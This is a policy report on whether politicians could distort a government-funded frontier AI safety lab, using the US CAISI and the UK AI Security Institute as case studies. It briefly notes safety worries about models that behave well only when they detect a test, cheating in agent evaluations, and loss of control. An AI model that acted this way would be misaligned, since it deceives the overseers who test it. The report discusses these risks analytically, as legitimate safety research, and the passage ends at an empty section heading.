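# Political control of government-funded frontier AI development

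## What a publicly funded frontier lab would be and how politicians could control it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, draft a letter and answer chemistry questions, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading models. Some researchers and think tanks want governments to fund a frontier lab too (a "public safety lab" in this report), which would build models mainly to learn how to make them safe.

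A publicly funded lab with nothing to sell could hold a model back for a year, or publish results that no company would want its customers to read. But it would answer to politicians, who have their own goals. The question is what they could do to the lab, and whether that would distort its work more than commercial pressure distorts private labs' work.

### What a frontier model costs

Developers make these models by deep learning. They feed enormous quantities of text and other data to a large network of simple computing units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the "weights") whenever the network makes a mistake. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand or fully understands it, so developers rely on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, often made before release. According to the *International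 AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

The definition of a frontier model is partly a convention. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines it as a broadly trained, general model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. Starting by January 2027, a state department must consider every year whether that definition still fits.

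The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, staff and computing power to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs much more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23% and 12% of their research computing budgets on final runs, respectively.

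A lab that follows the leaders might skip some of that exploration and need fewer resources. Denain and Wu looked for this effect but had only three companies to compare, and they found the evidence inconclusive. In any case, the saving would do little for a lab whose purpose is to find dangers before companies encounter them.

The sums have grown since. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens. No research agency could free up that much by cutting other programmes, so a publicly funded safety lab would need politicians' explicit approval from the start, and probably repeatedly after that.

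### The case for a public lab

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push developers to prioritize speed over managing risk, and that they have reasons to withhold important information. One safety argument for a public lab is that it would have less reason to do either.

The closest thing to a design for a publicly funded frontier lab is known as "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argues in *CERN for AI* that the EU cannot rely on foreign, profit-driven companies or on regulation alone to solve the problem of trustworthy AI. CFG would make that scientific problem the lab's core mission, spread the work over several research bets and give the lab €35 billion over three years. That is a little under €12 billion a year, about a third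 of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on computing. CFG also wants the lab's governance to be both "agile and democratic", two qualities that are in tension. It bases the institutional design on ARPA, the US defence research agency, and tries to add democratic accountability.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a more modest option, a government-funded centre independent of commercial interests that would mostly test models companies have already trained. The computing for testing costs millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version of the centre to an existing institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The centre would do part of a public safety lab's job at a tiny fraction of the price, but it could study only what companies had chosen to build and agreed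 to share.

*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for "public AI" in general. It is mainly about access, with safety as one part of it. Tan and colleagues argue that releasing "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, is not enough to keep AI in public hands, though many companies do it. Someone still has to pay for the chips that run the models and for the further training that makes them useful. The company can also change its mind. They point to reports that Meta will release no successor to its open Llama 4 model, and to Alibaba's withdrawal of a free coding tool in April 2026. Outside testers also depend on the company, which can cut off their access, and they often cannot check whether the version they are testing is the one the public uses.

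Tan and colleagues want public money for the whole life of a model, access for everyone, institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private firms. Public funding could also come with conditions, such as guaranteed access for auditors. They report that European countries have split their resources among so many national models that none had enough computing power to reach the frontier, and that the results remain "unremarkable" compared with the best open models from companies. The largest current effort, a consortium of 20 institutions, has a little over 10 million chip-hours on European supercomputers. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, that is worth very roughly $15 million to $30 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

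Tan and colleagues also address the objection most relevant here, that public technology projects are slow, cannot attract talent and are easy to capture. They call this a valid concern, but reply that well-run public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, that governments already spend money on AI and could spend it better, and that public AI need not be government-only. Non-profit organisations could receive the funds, or several countries could share control. Their examples of bodies that resist capture are CERN, the European Research Council (which funds academic research) and the W3C (which sets standards for the web).

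The examples Tan and colleagues give are a decent answer to concerns about inefficiency but a weak one to concerns about political capture. GPS and the internet show that public money can produce remarkable technology, but both grew out of US defence programmes, so they are poor evidence that governments let researchers choose their own purposes. CERN is a better example because it answers to more than twenty governments, and no single minister can redirect it. A national lab would lack that protection, though, and its models would answer citizens' questions about politics, which nothing CERN produces does. Tan and colleagues do not explain which features of these projects kept politicians out, so it is hard to know what a lab should copy.

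FAS makes a stronger case on recruitment. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most US government workers' pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. If an outside organisation runs the lab under contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, the lab can pay more than the civil service does. FAS also expects the freedom to publish to attract people whom companies don't allow to publish. If that is right, an order to stop publishing would cause the lab to lose staff.

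Some critics reject the idea of a publicly funded frontier lab altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer treats proposals for central management or public ownership of AI as the latest version of a demand made during every technological revolution.

### Five means of control

Political control is any power of elected officials or their appointees to change what a body studies, builds, says or publishes. The term is neutral, since most voters would be alarmed if a government had no way to influence a multi-billion-euro laboratory. Politicians would have five main ways to control such a laboratory.

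The most obvious means of control is money. A legislature permits public spending by a law called an appropriation, often for one year at a time. It can later cancel the money by another law (a rescission), and the executive may withhold or delay what the legislature has granted (an impoundment). For example, a budget committee could renew every salary at the lab but remove the computing budget, leaving several hundred researchers without the computing power to run their experiments.

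Appointments are an easier means of control, because whoever picks the director or the board can change a lab's direction without changing its budget or founding law. In April 2026 the US government's centre for testing AI models gained a director and lost him within days, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some countries try to limit this power by setting up an arm's-length body, a publicly funded organisation in which law or custom keeps ministers out of daily decisions. This limit is weaker if ministers still choose the people who make those decisions.

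Rules on model outputs have no real equivalent in a physics laboratory. People talk to language models, and a government may care a great deal about the answers they get. A ministry could require the lab's model to describe a disputed border only in the government's terms. Such a rule might also change the model's other behaviour in ways its drafters did not intend, because developers have to train the new behaviour into the same weights that produce all the others.

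Politicians can use secrecy to control what the lab tells the outside world. The strongest form is classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and was still withholding it from the public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy is harder to judge at a safety lab because some findings, such as a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model, are dangerous to publish.

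Politicians could also control the lab by assigning its missions. A defence ministry could ask it to lend half of its chips, for one year, to a search for weaknesses in a rival state's networks. If the loan stretched to five years, the result would be mission drift, a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its founding purpose. FAS cites a panel of experts on government research centres who thought that the best sponsors set "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. Existing centres have not always had that freedom. FAS mentions complaints of micromanagement after the US Department of Energy tightened its oversight, and separate worries about mission creep. The rule also protects only the lab's methods, so a sponsor could follow it and still assign a safety lab work unrelated to safety.

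### Accountability, capture and product pressure

Political control of a lab is democratically accountable when officials exercise it in public, under known rules, and for purposes voters could judge. It is political capture when officials use it to serve those in office, or one faction, against the lab's legal purpose, though the formal arrangements can look identical in both cases.

Suppose a minister orders a public safety lab to stop publishing its tests of how well models write computer viruses, because criminals have been using the last report as a guide. The lab's founding law gives the minister the power to do this. The minister publishes the order with reasons, sets it to expire after six months, and answers a committee's questions about it. Voters who think the order is a mistake know that the minister is responsible for it.

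Suppose instead that an election is three weeks away, and the lab's next report will show how easily a model can break into a tax system that the same minister bought. An adviser telephones the director and reads out the same order. The researchers lose the same papers as before. The two cases differ in procedure and purpose, and usually only the procedure leaves a record. The minister may also have mixed motives, including a sincere belief that criminals would read the report. An order that officials classify for a good reason fits neither definition well, because it serves the lab's legal purpose but gives voters nothing to judge.

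Product pressure is the influence of customers, investors and competitors on a private laboratory's decisions. It can have much the same effects as political control without anyone giving an order. A company that expects a rival to release a model soon may cut a two-week safety test to three days, and a researcher whose results would frighten customers may never get the paper through internal review.

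### How to compare the cases

The available evidence comes from very different places, including nuclear agencies, broadcasters and AI companies. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. What changed in the body's research, in its model's behaviour or in what it published? Threats that led to nothing are weaker evidence than a cancelled project.
2. How quickly did it change? Researchers can plan around a decline over five years, but not around a letter that stops work on Friday.
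3. Could outsiders see it? If they could not, nobody was in a position to object.
4. Did anyone reverse it, and how long did that take?
5. Did it come by a public legal act, or informally? A court can review a statute or a written order, while a telephone call gives it little to work with.

The third question reveals a bias in the evidence. Control that stayed hidden does not appear in any record, so the known cases are disproportionately clumsy and public. Evidence of product pressure is biased in the same way, because companies do not have to disclose most of their internal decisions.

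No public frontier safety lab exists, so every case this method uses is an analogy. Some government bodies test models without building any, some states pay for models well behind the frontier, and other relevant institutions have never worked on AI. The analogies could mislead in either direction. A small testing office is easier to pressure than a €35 billion laboratory would be, but politicians also have much less reason to want control of it.

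Private labs also face political control, so a public lab's exposure to it should be judged against theirs. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company for a public fund. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats an unpublished White House framework as a licensing system in practice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a state project that monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect shut private companies out of frontier training without nationalising any of them.

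A private lab is therefore under some political control and a great deal of product pressure. A public safety lab would be under more political control and less product pressure, though perhaps still some, because CFG would let its laboratory accept money from companies after rigorous screening.

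## The US AI Safety Institute under two administrations

The US government's closest equivalent to a public safety lab is a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models but does not build them. Its staff examine companies' models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. The office has had three names since 2023, and two presidents have wanted different things from it.

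### From "safety" to "standards"

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies.

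The institute therefore needed companies' consent. In 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute still published some results in late 2024, from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it conducted with its British counterpart.

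The Republican Party promised in the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," though the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary.

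The new name came with a new list of duties. The office's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has nearly the same list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares the list with the goals in the institute's 2024 strategy.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The centre since June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
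| Guidance | Develop and spread safety practices | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Work with others | Support institutions and coordination around AI safety | Coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign governments | Part of the same coordination goal | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of international standards |
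| Rivals' models | No separate goal | Assess their abilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |

"Security" has mostly replaced "safety". The Congressional Research Service sees the same apparent shift across federal AI policy, from questions such as whether a model's behaviour matches human values to questions such as how to protect systems from attack. The phrase "demonstrable risks" may narrow the work further, because safety researchers worry about models that behave well only when they detect a test, and that danger is hard to demonstrate before something goes wrong. But the list does not forbid such research, and the centre's staff have done some work of this kind, including a blog post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

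The duty to resist foreign regulation creates a conflict of interest. If the centre found that a leading American model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, its report would be strong evidence for a European official who wanted stricter rules, and the centre might then have to argue against those rules. The duty covers only unnecessary regulation, and a government agency is supposed to represent its country. But the centre's staff must judge which rules are unnecessary, and they work for a Commerce Secretary with strong views on the matter.

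Even so, the 2025 change looks more like democratic accountability than political capture. Voters knew that the new president opposed his predecessor's AI policy. The department announced the new name and duties publicly, so anyone could compare them with the old ones. The events of 2026 are harder to classify.

### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. Within days it chose Chris Fall instead. At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

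Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. The Post reported that officials asked him to resign, which implies that he held the job, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* puts his time there at four days. Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Fall. The Daily Signal also corrected an earlier version of its story, which had said that Burns left the centre. These accounts may not conflict much, since a new employee's first week can consist largely of onboarding.

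None of them mentions any doubt about his competence. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction. If the Post is right, the only objection to him was his former employer. A public frontier lab would struggle to recruit if it excluded people on those grounds, because most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at one of a few companies, and a president can fall out with any of them.

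The replacement was well qualified. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The Commerce Department had therefore replaced an expert with someone who also had a scientific background, but who had already served under Trump.

Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment, Axios' *Scoop* reported. A Commerce official told the outlet that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had called him "the next Director" without mentioning an end date. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November there was still none. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on 30 June, was running the centre alongside his main job.

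A vacancy can weaken an office even if no one intends it to. An acting director with a whole agency to run has little time to argue with the White House over one small part of it, and the administration can replace them at any time.

### The halt on publishing

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was still director, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and codebreaking.

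Under the order, the director of the NSA determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies can volunteer a model for assessment, and if it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence.

CAISI's mission included testing models for cyber risks, but the order does not name CAISI. NIST is only consulted on the design of the process, and the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director is to consult about the threshold. CAISI's mission also covers only unclassified evaluations. An intelligence agency was therefore more likely to take over the work the more dangerous a model's hacking ability looked.

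The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order left the agencies' technical roles and the resources for them unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, while the security agencies keep the final decision.

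The order does not tell CAISI to stop publishing. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing models internally.

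A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction. Rivalry between offices may also have played a part, since a testing office can lose its right to publish in such a dispute even if nobody dislikes its findings. The Journal's sources said some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published later that month, describes a deepening clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response to advanced AI.

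Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the order's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also argued that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, but he did not argue that the public needed to know about dangers in American models.

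Budd, a senator from the president's own party, cited the Journal's article as his source and apparently learned from it that the federal office had stopped reporting its results.

### Was the halt selective?

CAISI published another evaluation three weeks after Budd's letter, so the halt was not total. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The centre finished the work on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

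CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But it appeared to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

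Publishing the report on GLM-5.2 seems inconsistent with the reported reason for the halt, since the report could help a criminal choose a model for an attack. Officials could reply that anyone can already download and test GLM-5.2, and that businesses need the warning. An unreleased American model is different because a company shares it in confidence and still has time to fix the flaws. That distinction would be reasonable, and officials could easily have stated it in a public rule.

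The halt may have covered only American models, or only models that companies share before release. Officials may instead have made an exception after Budd praised this type of report. The timing fits either explanation.

The centre's published evaluations already tended to focus on Chinese models before June. Budd's two examples, from September 2025 and May 2026, are both about DeepSeek. If officials let the centre publish on Chinese models but not on American ones, readers will regularly see official evidence about the weaknesses of only one country's products. This could give them a false overall impression even if every sentence is accurate.

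The pause also seems to have continued after the reason for it had passed. The order's deadline for the new testing process fell at the start of August, and the White House finished its framework that month. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

### "Super Intelligence" and a new chain of command

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), agencies had to change the term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but old rules, contracts and grants were exempt. The new term covers whatever US law already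 defines as AI, and Kratsios got 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

The agencies obeyed quickly. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

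As far as anyone can tell, this did little harm to the centre's research, but it does make careful writing harder. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but it is now also the centre's official term for simpler systems such as spam filters. A public lab that published warnings about superintelligence would have to explain each time which meaning it intended.

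Changes in who supervises the centre matter more. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as its four leaders. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of them is from the Commerce Department or NIST.

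About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

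The Information also reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, White House officials were helping to run it around the time Burns lost the directorship, well before the halt on publishing. Cairncross would then have been a manager of the office when he gave it instructions in June, although his role had not been publicly announced.

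### Money and the case for the White House

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours. Congress allowed the institute up to the same amount in 2024, so the figure reflects a low priority under both presidents rather than punishment by the second. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

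The administration has expanded safety testing, and its supporters can cite this as evidence that it does not want the testing to stop. Axios reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. These add to the agreements that Biden's institute had with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the department had already renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan.

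The security argument for withholding some results is also sound, because a precise account of how to get past a model's safeguards can help an attacker long before the company fixes the problem. This justifies removing details or delaying a report, but the centre could have published a summary of each American model's results without describing how to bypass the safeguards.

Closeness to the president might also give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, according to a view reported by the Associated Press. Executive Order 14409 gave the centre no named role, and leaving it out might have been harder if its leaders had worked nearby. So far, though, the known results of White House attention are a halt on publishing and a vacant directorship, while the budget remains small.

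Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, product pressure would affect a public body too, through politicians. There is little evidence for this. OpenAI's request suggests that at least one big company wants a stronger centre, and none of the reports describes a company asking for the halt.

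### Answers to the five questions

The centre's duties changed in 2025, and its leadership and publications changed in 2026. There is no evidence that anyone altered a test result or cancelled a test. The centre does not build models, so the case cannot show what politicians would do to a model's answers.

The institute's new duties came more than four months after Trump's inauguration. Changes came faster in 2026. Burns lasted at most four days, and news of the publication halt came a week after the executive order. A lab running year-long experiments could not plan around changes like these.

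Outsiders could see both renamings and the text of the orders. They learned about the halt, the reason for Burns's removal and the new reporting line from journalists, whose sources were mostly anonymous. They still cannot see what the unpublished tests found. This is the most serious loss, because people cannot object to the suppression of findings they don't know about.

CAISI mostly did not resume publishing its research on frontier AI models. The Office of Senator Ted Budd issued *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the press release that accompanied his letter, on 30 June. The GLM-5.2 report followed in July, though it is unclear whether it was a response. Four months later, the Associated Press still found no general return to publishing.

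**Was there a public legal act?** Trump used formal orders to create the new testing process and to rename the technology. The restrictions on the centre were imposed informally, through an unpublished instruction and a reporting line that exists by request. Congress has never set out the centre's purpose in a permanent law, though Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for one. The Commerce Department can therefore change that purpose by rewriting a list on a website, which makes political capture hard even to identify.

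## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same job as the American centre, and neither has its own statute. Its staff test companies' models, often before release, and study how to make them safer, but they do not build frontier models. The institute has had a calmer three years than the American centre, with much more money and support from prime ministers of two parties.

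### From taskforce to security institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility that people could lose control of AI completely.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

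The government also changed the subjects the institute works on. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory.

The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The American list of duties, written four months later, mentions only "demonstrable risks".

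Kyle made his announcement on the day that US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European limits on speech at the same conference. The UK government may have dropped bias and free speech partly to avoid a quarrel with Washington, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Did the research change?

Research on bias is the clearest loss. In early 2024 the institute described an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to teenagers. The model usually recommended becoming a diplomat to a teenager who liked French and history if researchers said the parents were affluent, but rarely if they said the parents were less affluent. That experiment would be hard to justify under the new remit. A public safety lab could easily lose the same kind of work, because politicians argue about bias and speech far more than about topics such as methods for detecting deception in a model.

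Most of its other work was already about security before the government renamed the institute. Its tests in 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, models' ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. The same subjects dominate its later reports. One from December 2025, quoted in a copy of Wikipedia's article *AI Security Institute*, found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

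The institute did not avoid politics completely, either. Also in December 2025, *Science* published the institute's study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which had nearly 77,000 participants. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The study is close to the "misinformation" part of the 2023 remit, although the institute can also present it as research on a security threat.

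The institute's grants also combine new language with familiar work. A 2024 programme offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. The £5 million Challenge Fund that followed the renaming had the same limit per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The government said the new fund would contribute to national security, public confidence and the adoption of AI, but its research topics included protecting critical systems from failure.

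In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment is a safety problem in the older sense of the word, and the fund was three times the size of the Challenge Fund. This is probably the best evidence that the institute's focus on security did not displace its work on safety. Some of the support came from outside government, including from Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic, so the fund's size does not show how much the Treasury would have spent alone.

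The institute continued to publish in 2026, including after the American centre was told to stop reporting on its model reviews. One study featured on the institute's website compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers test frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

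The renaming therefore removed one subject, added another and left most of the published work alone.

### A body that a prime minister can move

The institute is part of a government department. It has no founding statute, and Parliament has not placed an independent board between it and ministers. In November 2024 Kyle said a planned AI law would make it an arm's-length body. It was still an ordinary part of Kyle's old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week.

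Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced a new agency to run pensions, recruitment and government cars "at arm's length", which gave those services more formal distance from ministers than the institute has.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports worries that the reorganisation scattered AI policy across too many departments. One consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October. But there is little sign that the institute stopped working. At the end of November, four months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the institute's website still described it as part of that department.

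The institute is a unit of the civil service, so the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires the department to choose the institute's directors on merit after an open competition. This gives the directors some protection from patronage, but does not protect the institute's remit or existence. Ministers have more freedom over senior advisory roles, such as the one to which Hogarth was originally appointed.

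For part of 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time jobs that September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce. The White House's plan to bring American testing officials under its own supervision has a similar logic, but the British government announced Leung's roles publicly.

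Her double role gave researchers a direct route to the prime minister, but it also meant that one person helped to run the testing and advised the politician who might dislike the results. So far this closeness has mostly helped. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, used *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to brief him on the growing risks of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

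Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes. American officials, by contrast, were restricting their testers' reports at the time. Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI safety, and the letter helped him argue for one, but a prime minister who had just promised voters a boom in AI investment could have left it unpublished.

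### Money for several years

The government's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million. DSIT's *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) divides this into £60 million a year for four financial years, starting in April 2026, to "maintain current operations". The previous year's budget was £66 million, so the plan cut annual funding by about 9% in cash terms, and inflation would reduce its value further over the following three years.

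A researcher who starts a three-year project at the institute can see planned funding through to the end of it, which staff at the American centre cannot. The funding is not legally guaranteed. DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that did not deliver the expected results, and Parliament still approves departments' spending each year.

Ministers have since increased the institute's planned funding. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If that money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise to about £100 million a year.

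The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting excellent researchers despite paying less than companies do. This is encouraging for a public safety lab, but a lab that trained frontier models would need many more people and would compete for more expensive engineers.

### Intelligence agencies

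The institute had links with intelligence agencies before "security" was added to its name. The 2023 taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was the institute's interim director in early 2026. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In October 2026 the two bodies were studying how the government should respond to a major incident involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

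These links are useful because testing whether a model can help attack a power grid requires knowing how real attackers work, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2025, AI Now, an American research institute that is often critical of AI companies, raised concerns about the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI for defence and national security despite the models' own vulnerabilities.

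There is no public evidence that the institute has moved from testing dangerous abilities to building weapons or spying tools. But the partnership makes such a move easier, and secrecy would make it harder to notice. The institute can at least still publish under its own name.

### Seventeen days without new models

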